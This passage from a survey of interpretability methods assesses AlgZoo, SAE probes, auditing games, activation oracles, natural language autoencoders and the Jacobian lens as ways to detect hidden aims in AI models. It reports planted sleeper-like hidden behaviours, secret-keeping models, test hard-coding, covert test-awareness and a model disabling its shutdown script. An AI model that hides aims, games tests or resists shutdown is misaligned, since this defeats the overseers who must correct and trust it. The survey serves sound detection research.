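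One way around the problem is to accept a good estimate instead of a proof. ARC takes this approach with AlgZoo, a collection of very small networks (8 to 1,408 weights) that it published in January 2026.

ARC's practical test compares an explanation with plain sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. If the true accuracy is p and someone tries n inputs, the average squared error of the estimate is

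p(1 − p) / n

The 432-weight network is right 95.3% of the time. Estimating that accuracy from 10,000 random inputs typically gives an error of about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation passes if it leads to an equally good estimate from the weights with no more computation. To rule out lucky guesses, ARC adds random noise to the weights and averages the error over many altered versions of the network.

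For the 10-weight network, the explanation gives the error rate in a handful of calculations, while measuring it would take tens of thousands of samples. The explanation roughly matches sampling for the 32-weight network but still does worse than sampling for the 432-weight network. Most of the neurons that ARC hasn't explained have too many connections to separate, and the approximations in the analysis lead to errors that ARC can't yet account for.

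People can measure a model's ordinary accuracy by sampling, but sampling can easily miss very rare failures. If a model behaves well on a million random prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a billion prompts. An estimate derived from the model's weights might detect such a risk before anyone observes a failure. ARC is working on this use in particular, but so far it is only a research aim.

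### How hard it is to find a circuit

Some of the difficulty may be unavoidable. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) treat circuit finding as a computational problem in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. The problem is to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most a certain size that gives the same output as the whole network, on a single given input in one version and on every input in the other. Trying every circuit is infeasible, because even 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, subsets.

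Their results depend on two unproven assumptions:

- If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves either version for all networks in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Computer scientists widely believe this assumption, and it is still open.
- If FPT ≠ W[1], the problem stays hard in a further sense. One might hope that the cost becomes manageable when certain quantities are small, such as the width of the layers, the size of the weights or the size of the circuit. Under this assumption, keeping them small is not enough.

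Adolfi and colleagues also prove that finding approximate answers is infeasible, for some standard definitions of "approximate".

Many other hardness results in computer science relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, recounts how OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The results on circuits don't use this hypothesis, so they still hold under the assumptions above. However, the hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one reason to believe the second assumption.

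These theorems limit what researchers can guarantee more than what they can find. They concern the hardest possible networks, which Adolfi and colleagues construct from difficult graph problems. Trained networks may be easier, and researchers often find circuits that work well. But they generally can't show that a circuit is the smallest one, or that a general method will succeed on the next network.

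### Showing that something is absent

One case is enough to show that a model contains a mechanism, if researchers change the mechanism and get the predicted result. This is why Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs." The swap from Texas to California shows that Haiku used an intermediate step on that prompt. This holds whatever the error nodes contain, and would hold even if the graph had left out most of the model.

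To show that a model doesn't contain something, researchers have to rule out every place it could be. A hidden aim might be in the residual, in the attention patterns, in a backup part that becomes active only when another fails, or in a form the tool can't read. It might also depend on an input nobody has tried.

Lindsey and colleagues met both situations when they studied how Haiku writes rhyming verse. Before the model began the second line of one couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line ended with "rabbit". Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the ending, so the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, and the researchers can't tell which using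 this method.

Detecting a hidden aim in a model can be much stronger evidence than failing to detect one. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and their tool detects such aims in a quarter of the models that have them and gives a false alarm in 1% of those that don't. If the tool finds an aim, the probability rises to about 74%. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 8%.

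A better tool, with a detection rate of 90%, would reduce the probability to about 1% if it found nothing. Researchers can estimate this rate by hiding aims in test models and counting how many the tool finds, but the estimate may be too high for aims that arise in some other way. The false-alarm rate matters just as much. If the first tool's rate were 25% instead of 1%, the tool would be no better than chance, and a positive result would leave the probability at 10%. Researchers therefore need to test a tool on random networks and on models known to lack the aim before claiming that an aim is present, just as they need broad coverage before claiming that one is absent.

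## Whether partial knowledge is worth its cost

A tool that finds hidden aims more often than chance may still not be worth using. Partial knowledge of a network is worth extracting if the improvement in decisions outweighs the money and effort spent extracting it plus the harm from the errors it causes. The fair comparison is with the best simpler method given the same money and effort, because a company that skips internal analysis can spend the savings on something else.

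### An invented example

Suppose a company plans to release 100 models, and ten of them hide a fault that would cost 50 units each after release. With ordinary tests, which never look inside the models, the company finds six of the ten. With internal analysis as well, it finds eight. The analysis costs 0.3 units per model, or 30 in total. It also raises five false alarms, each of which costs 4 units in delays and extra checks. All these numbers are invented. The gain from adding the analysis is

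2 × 50 − 30 − 5 × 4 = 50

Small changes to the numbers make a large difference:

| What the company adds | Extra faults found | Value of finding them | Cost of the work | Cost of false alarms | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal analysis | 2 | 100 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Internal analysis, with less success | 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| More ordinary testing | 1 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| More ordinary testing, with more success | 2 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

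The gain vanishes if the analysis finds one extra fault instead of two, or if each of the two would have cost only 25 units. With so few faults, luck alone could make the difference between finding one and two, so a single successful trial is weak evidence that a tool is worth buying.

If the company spends the same 30 units on more ordinary testing and finds one extra fault, its net gain is 20 units. Internal analysis is still better, but by 30 units rather than 50. If the extra testing finds two faults, testing is better by 20 units.

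The 30 units also exclude the cost of developing the tool. A gain of 50 on 100 models is half a unit per model, so a tool that cost 500 units to develop would break even only after 1,000 models.

Companies rarely know these numbers, and how much harm an error does depends on how they use the knowledge. Someone looking for ideas to test loses little by following up a wrong one. A monitor for a known danger runs all the time, so it must not raise too many false alarms. An explanation of an incident has to be right about that incident. To certify a model as safe, people have to be right that the dangers they did not find are not there.

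### Detecting a known property

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect prompts in which a user intends harm. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, including any that match the right answer in the training data only by coincidence. A probe built from a few readable SAE features should be less likely to learn such coincidences.

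The team trained both kinds of probe on activations from Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, using about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to comply. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The team tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

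They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could properly separate even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had predicted they would do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

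Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's version of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the activations themselves. The team also considered the possibility that "harmful intent" is not a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not help.

SAEs might have been unsuited to this one task, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They simulated a researcher who has five ordinary kinds of probe, picks the one that does best on validation data, and measures its performance on fresh test data. Then they added SAE probes to the choices and checked whether test performance improved. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test, where each kind of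 probe is an arrow. It is similar to the test in the invented example, but it ignores the cost of the SAE.

SAE probes failed even by that standard. With plenty of balanced data, the simulated researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. SAE probes didn't meaningfully improve results when training examples were scarce or one answer was rare, and they did no better than ordinary probes when many training labels were wrong.

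A feature can fail even when its label looks accurate. In one task, probes had to detect the phrase "living room". One SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, but it scored only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

The choice of baseline also affected the results. SAE probes that read only the last token of a prompt beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. That figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole prompt but the ordinary probes still read only the last token, and fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use the whole prompt too. Without that last comparison, the study would have reported real progress. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they had wanted SAEs to win, but promising results disappeared whenever they tried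 hard to find a strong baseline.

Although SAEs did badly, these results still support looking inside networks, because the probes that did best also read activations. In a 2026 overview of the field, the blog Astral Codex Ten calls linear probes the "dumbest possible technique" but also says they are heavily used in interpretability. Linear probes take little compute because the model has already produced the activations, so the probe only calculates a weighted sum.

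Even when a monitor is very accurate, most of its alarms can be false if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a monitor screens 100 harmful requests and a million harmless ones. If it catches 99 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the harmless ones, it raises 1,000 false alarms, and only about 9% of its alarms are real. The monitor may still be worthwhile if a more expensive check, such as a second language model, then has to read only the 1,099 flagged requests.

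### Steering a model towards a concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

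3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A single zero makes the whole score zero, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. The group also tested how well each method detects the concepts in text, using the same 0.5-to-1 scale as above.

| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (2 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
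| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with a matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
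| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer, scoring more than five times as high as SAE features. Its lead was larger in the bigger model, presumably because that model follows instructions better. With ReFT-r1, which the group developed for the study, steering through activations came much closer to fine-tuning than it had with earlier methods.

The best methods for detecting concepts from activations did slightly better than asking a language model. But counting words did nearly as well, so most of these concepts must have been easy to spot from vocabulary alone. We can therefore learn little from these results about detecting something as subtle as deception.

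The two SAE rows show that many of the features detected concepts better than their published descriptions suggested. When Wu and colleagues chose features using labelled examples instead of those descriptions, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering didn't improve, though, so a feature that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer the model towards it well.

Each labelled example cost less than $0.00006, and the group used 144 per concept, so the examples for one concept cost less than one cent. At that price, examples for 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. When people can name the concepts they want, getting thousands of features at once from a trained SAE therefore saves them little money.

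Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly overturned the steering result. They labelled SAE features using the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. For several of the site's forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting was still better.

This result conflicts with AxBench less than it seems to, because AxBench starts with a concept that someone wants to control, while Jørgensen and Hansen start with the features and keep those that are easiest to label. A developer who needs a particular concept may not find it among those features. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it more useful for research than for products.

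Prompting is also not always an alternative. Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests to change what the model took its situation to be, and telling it that a test scenario was real might not have worked.

### Looking for something unknown

The Google DeepMind team did find one good use for SAEs. While checking which features best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, they noticed a feature that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless training data contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team removed this and similar differences before the main comparison. The cleaner data probably helped the linear probe too, so its near-perfect score partly reflects work done with SAEs.

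Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human and AI-written text. One SAE feature distinguished the two fairly well, but it was mostly responding to punctuation, which differed because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The researchers later reached the same conclusion without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at what activated it most.

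SAEs still have some advantages here. Public websites already describe many features, and an SAE can identify several separate patterns, whereas an ordinary probe gives only one direction. Mistakes are also easy to check, since anyone who suspects that question marks are the problem can count them. Google DeepMind's team later concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovery, but that someone who already knows what to study does better by building a dataset for it.

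Finding a flaw in a dataset is much easier than finding a hidden aim in a model. To measure how well people can find hidden aims, researchers run auditing games, in which they hide something in a model and ask others to find it. The organisers know the answer, so they can check whether a tool helped.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two early auditing games with human teams. In the first, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model secretly aimed to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers. In the second, auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and seeing only the models' inputs and outputs (black-box access) was not enough.

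The first game shows that an audit can succeed, but not that SAEs were necessary. A researcher involved in it later wrote that semantic search, which looks for text with a similar meaning, had been a good baseline. The researcher concluded from results like this that success with an SAE is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first appears, and that tasks where interpretability beats simple methods are rarer than people had thought. Black-box access failed in the second game, but that doesn't by itself show that internal methods would have worked.

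### Models that keep secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and the third gave advice based on the assumption that the user was a man or, in another version, a woman. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, then had to guess the secret.

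The best methods were black-box. In one, called prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and the model continues from there. In the other, the model writes the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. Both methods let the auditor guess the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The secret word was harder to guess, and no method worked well when the auditor asked for it directly.

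The internal methods also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor either descriptions of active SAE features or words from the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to activations from a middle layer to find the words those activations make most likely. As a control, they took the same information from the original models, before the secret-keeping training. That information was mostly useless or misleading, so the useful signal did come from the secrets. The single words from the logit lens helped the auditor more than the feature descriptions did.

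The internal methods did worse partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little in the activations for a tool to find. Prefilling instead forces the model to continue a sentence that requires the secret.

An earlier draft of the paper reported much better results for internal methods on the secret word. The researchers then found that training on so little data had made the secret show up almost everywhere in the models' activations. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the advantage shrank. Someone choosing between tools based on the first draft would have overestimated internal methods because of how these models happened to be trained.

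### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues tried not to depend on one training method. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. There were four versions for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and within each pair, one was then trained not to confess by a milder method and the other by a stricter one.

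An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
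| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. They were effective because a helper tried many different prompts. Without a helper, the agent often used its tool badly or not at all. It never tried plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

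The success of the internal tools depended on how the model had been trained. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and given the milder training, they made almost no difference. With the stricter training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stricter training, no tool of any kind beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 points.

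In the invented example, the best of these averages, an increase from 40.2% to 46.9%, would mean finding 0.67 more faults among ten faulty models, worth 33.5 units. After paying 30 for the analysis, the company would have 3.5 units left, less than the cost of one false alarm. On the same models, the best black-box tool reached 86.6%, which would mean finding about 4.6 more faults, worth 232 units. The average is taken across internal tools, and activation oracles (a kind of verbalizer) and one form of steering did better than the rest.

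SAEs clearly helped in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. For one of them, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by chatting alone and in eight of 16 with SAEs. Features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs using activation oracles, and in 15 using either prefilling or text continuation with a helper. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped. When a helper had the model write users' messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

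An agent can also fail to use the right evidence after a tool finds it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty misled the agent because it made the models output false confessions to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between a tool's accuracy and its value to an investigator the tool-to-agent gap. The gap may narrow as agents improve, so the results for a small 2025 model are a poor guide to what a stronger investigator could do with the same tools.

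The success rates also do not account for false alarms. An agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one gets full credit, but a company would have to investigate all ten.

### How far the planted answers carry over

Both benchmarks may favour either internal tools or black-box tricks. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour can leave unusually clear traces in its activations, which favours internal tools. But the models are not very good at keeping secrets, which favours black-box tricks. A more capable model might not reveal its secret when a tester writes the start of its reply. Cywiński and colleagues say that future studies should test models that keep secrets better.

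*Pando* (2026) describes a benchmark that deals with the second problem by using a model that has nothing to admit when questioned. Its designers train a language model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, following a hidden tree of rules. An investigator then predicts the model's decisions in new cases. Because the designers know which pieces of information matter, they can check whether a tool that examines the model's internals has identified them, and whether it adds anything to what the model's answers alone reveal.

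The first problem is harder to solve. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from planted behaviours can vary greatly with the training method, and that a tool's advantage may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. AuditBench found the same variation, and nobody knows which of its four kinds of model most resembles a future model with a real hidden aim.

Outside auditors have usually had only black-box access to unreleased models, so internal analysis also requires them to persuade a company to share its weights or run the analysis itself.

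### Explaining an incident

After an incident, investigators already know what the model did and on which input. They can therefore concentrate on a few possible explanations, which is much easier than searching for any fault at all. An explanation doesn't have to be certain to be worth something, as another invented example shows. Suppose two explanations are equally likely, and each calls for a different repair costing 40 units. A company that picks one at random will need the second repair half the time, so it should expect to spend 60. If an analysis points to the right explanation 80% of the time, the expected cost falls to

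40 + 0.2 × 40 = 48

The company should therefore pay up to 12 units for the analysis. This assumes the company will notice when the first repair doesn't work. If the wrong repair only hides the problem, acting confidently on a mistaken explanation could cost the company far more than having no explanation.

The baseline for this use is reading the model's chain of thought and then changing the prompt. That was enough to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled its shutdown script. Internal analysis is worth more when the written reasoning is missing or misleading. Despite their negative results, Smith and colleagues were particularly hopeful about using SAEs to investigate mysterious failures.

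*Would this change your answer?* measures the value of a tool by comparing how well AI agents predict a model's behaviour with and without it. This is a sensible standard for explanations of incidents. If knowing the supposed cause doesn't help people predict what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances, it probably won't help them choose a repair.

### Certifying a model as safe

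In the first invented example, the company eventually releases 94 models if it uses only ordinary tests, and four of them (4.3%) are faulty. With internal analysis it releases 92, of which two (2.2%) are faulty. Halving the risk is valuable, but a customer who needs a safe model would still have about a one-in-50 chance of getting a faulty one.

If each fault cost 5,000 units instead of 50, the gain from the analysis would rise from 50 to 9,950, but the two faults the company missed would cost 10,000. More harmful faults make the analysis more valuable, but they also make it riskier to treat its result as a guarantee.

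A certificate would also need evidence that the tool finds rare features, since a dangerous mechanism might be active on very few inputs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and others very rare, as in real models. Four kinds of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally look reasonable. Three of them found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common.

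The same group then checked whether the usual tests on real models would reveal such a failure. They trained SAEs on Gemma and Llama models but kept some parts of the SAEs at or near their random starting values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for how well their features could be described, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 when the SAEs were used as probes, and 0.73 and 0.72 when they were used to edit what a model knows.

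These SAEs were only partly random. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which left up to 36% of its squared length free to change during training. The rest of the SAE could learn as usual. The result is stronger evidence against the tests than against SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests may be necessary but aren't enough to show that an SAE has found the features a model actually uses.

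## What AI assistants add to human analysis

A large model has far more features and neurons than people could label by hand, so researchers give much of the work to other AI systems. These systems label parts of a network, run experiments on it, or translate its activations into words. People still decide what to study and what counts as a good answer. They can check some kinds of work better than others.

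### Labelling neurons with GPT-4

In 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron, with the activation marked on each token, and wrote a short explanation. Given only this explanation and some text, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token. A program scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

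Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "the harbour was wet" are 0, 8, 0 and 2. The simulator predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0 from the explanation "words about ships and ports". The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is about 0.97, although the explanation doesn't account for the weak response to "wet".

People designed the score and chose the text, and each explanation was checked using simple arithmetic. An explanation that sounds good but predicts badly gets a low score. But the score covers only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output, and a low score can result from a poor simulator rather than a poor explanation. Few neurons in GPT-2 XL passed this test, far fewer than met the looser standard of Cammarata's audit.

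### Agents that run experiments

An agent is a language model that can use software and choose its next step based on the results, so it can test its own guesses. Goodfire used agents to describe individual neurons, while other agents look for the causes of a whole model's behaviour.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used AI agents to investigate surprising behaviour in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with a procedure from *Would this change your answer?*. The model answered each of 4,000 user prompts ten times. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for surprising behaviour in the answers to each prompt and wrote a yes-or-no question to identify it. An Opus agent then guessed at a cause, edited the prompt to test the guess, and collected ten new answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the question to check every answer for the behaviour. If the behaviour appears in nine answers out of ten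 before an edit and one out of ten afterwards, the edited words probably mattered.

People set up this procedure, but another call to Opus 4.6 scores each investigation from 1 to 10, and the researchers keep those that score at least 8. The checker may miss the same errors as the investigator. The counts of yes and no are a more independent check, but ten answers per batch is a small sample. If a behaviour occurs half the time regardless of the prompt, the yes counts in two batches of ten will differ by five or more about 4% of the time. An agent that tried 1,000 edits that had no effect would then find about 40 apparent causes, so the striking ones need a second run.

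### Activation oracles

Translating activations into words is the newest kind of help and the hardest to check. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about a target model's activations. Each oracle starts as a copy of its target.

To use an oracle, a researcher runs the target on a prompt and records activations from a middle layer. The researcher then writes a prompt for the oracle, with a placeholder token for each recorded activation and a question such as "What is the secret word?" At each placeholder, software adds the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h in an early layer:

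h → h + |h| · v/|v|

The added term always has the same length as h, so the oracle can process activations of any size. It then outputs an answer in ordinary words.

The training set has about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions the target was following, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded ones. Training takes only 10 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion.

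Karvonen and colleagues tried the oracles on the secret-keeping models from Cywiński and colleagues. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. For the encoded instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including black-box ones. No oracle was trained on activations from a model with a secret, so the oracles successfully generalised beyond their training.

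An oracle that is right 21% of the time gives mostly wrong answers, and these look like its right ones because it was never trained to express doubt. Karvonen and colleagues add that simply prompting a model already works well for some everyday tasks, such as detecting made-up facts.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions whose answers people already know, but for most activations nobody knows the correct description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

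A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the target. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation h and writes a description of a few hundred words. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces its best guess at the activation, ĥ. Training rewards the verbalizer when the squared distance between h and ĥ is small, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce that distance. The usual score is

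1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

It is 0 for descriptions that don't help at all and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and without preparation some early versions degenerated into garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the two models had not developed a private code.

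The NLA helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. In one case, its descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which people could read directly.

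Researchers can also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6's instructions stated that even numbers earned a reward, but a user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't specify which kind of number to give, so the description seems to have captured something the model used in choosing. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and did not recur through Anthropic's public service.

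Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for cases where a model recognized a test without saying so. They took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens in each answer and counted the answer as "aware" if a language model found a reference to testing in any of them. More than 5% of answers counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97%. Because a single flagged description is enough, even a grader that wrongly flagged only one description in 1,000 would produce at least one false flag in about 5% of answers. Two of the ordinary programming conversations (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing tests. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often a model believes it is in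 a test.

Finally, they gave NLAs to an AI agent and asked it to find out why a small Claude model had the hidden aim from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. That aim was to exploit flaws in how training scores answers, and part of the model's training data described an invented Oxford study of such flaws. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to this data, while SAEs did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports with a rubric that two researchers had adjusted until Claude's grades agreed with theirs on 22 examples. They had also changed the rubric to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which was reasonable but favoured agents with tools that produce such evidence.

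NLAs require a lot of compute. Raising the score for Gemma-3-27B from 0.38 to 0.71 took 16 GPUs a day and a half. Each description is about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical at roughly this scale.

### Reading words with a linear map

The Jacobian lens doesn't need a second language model. It builds on the logit lens, which works only if a middle layer stores concepts in the same directions as the last layer. The directions often differ, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by measuring how small changes in a middle layer affect the last one.

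These effects form a table called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the last layer changes when one number in the middle layer does. The table depends on the text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts. This gives one fixed table J for each layer, and the reading of an activation h is

softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the model's output matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result ranks the words that this activation tends to make the model more likely to write, now or later. Fitting J requires some work, but each reading afterwards takes only one matrix multiplication (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026).

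Neuronpedia, a website for exploring networks, illustrates the lens by asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing any reasoning, and people can use the lens to look for the unwritten step, "spider", in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude models in safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared. Removing the directions for those words could bring out misbehaviour that the models had not shown before.

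Results on small models are mixed. The forum post *J-Lens* reports that the new lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, though the post fitted its lenses on far less text than Anthropic did. The tutorial *The Jacobian lens* gave a more recent model, with 0.8 billion weights, a French prompt meaning "the season after summer is". The new lens ranked the concepts "season" and "summer" first or second in some middle layers, while the logit lens ranked them 999th or lower.

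Even on large models, readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The post *R-lens* describes a revised lens that reduces this noise by holding some quantities constant in the backward calculation, so that errors build up less. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the revised lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the original first showed it at layer 14. The advantage was absent in the smallest models and grew with model size.

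Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built this change into the J++ lens. They also sorted activations into clusters, fitted a Jacobian to each, and combined the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. The result is still one linear map per layer. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

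| | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person supplies | Activations and a question | One activation | One activation |
| A person receives | An answer | Several short paragraphs | A ranked list of words |
| How it is fitted | Questions with known answers | Rebuilding activations from text | Averaging derivatives over 1,000 prompts |
| Reported cost | 90 GPU-hours for a model with 70 billion weights | 576 GPU-hours for a model with 27 billion weights | One matrix multiplication per reading, after fitting |

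The lens is a fixed table of numbers, so any invented explanation of an activation would come from the person reading its list of tokens. But because it works mainly with single tokens, it can't directly express an idea like "the user is probably a native Russian speaker". *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls the lens a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens, but notes that it reveals little about how a model computes the variables it finds.

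### Where the words come from

A language model can write fluently whether or not it has evidence for what it writes. Suppose a verbalizer reads a target model's activations from a prompt about Japan and correctly answers that the currency is the yen. The target may have been representing the yen, or the verbalizer may have recovered the word "Japan" from the activations and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. In the second case, we would learn nothing new about the target from the answer.

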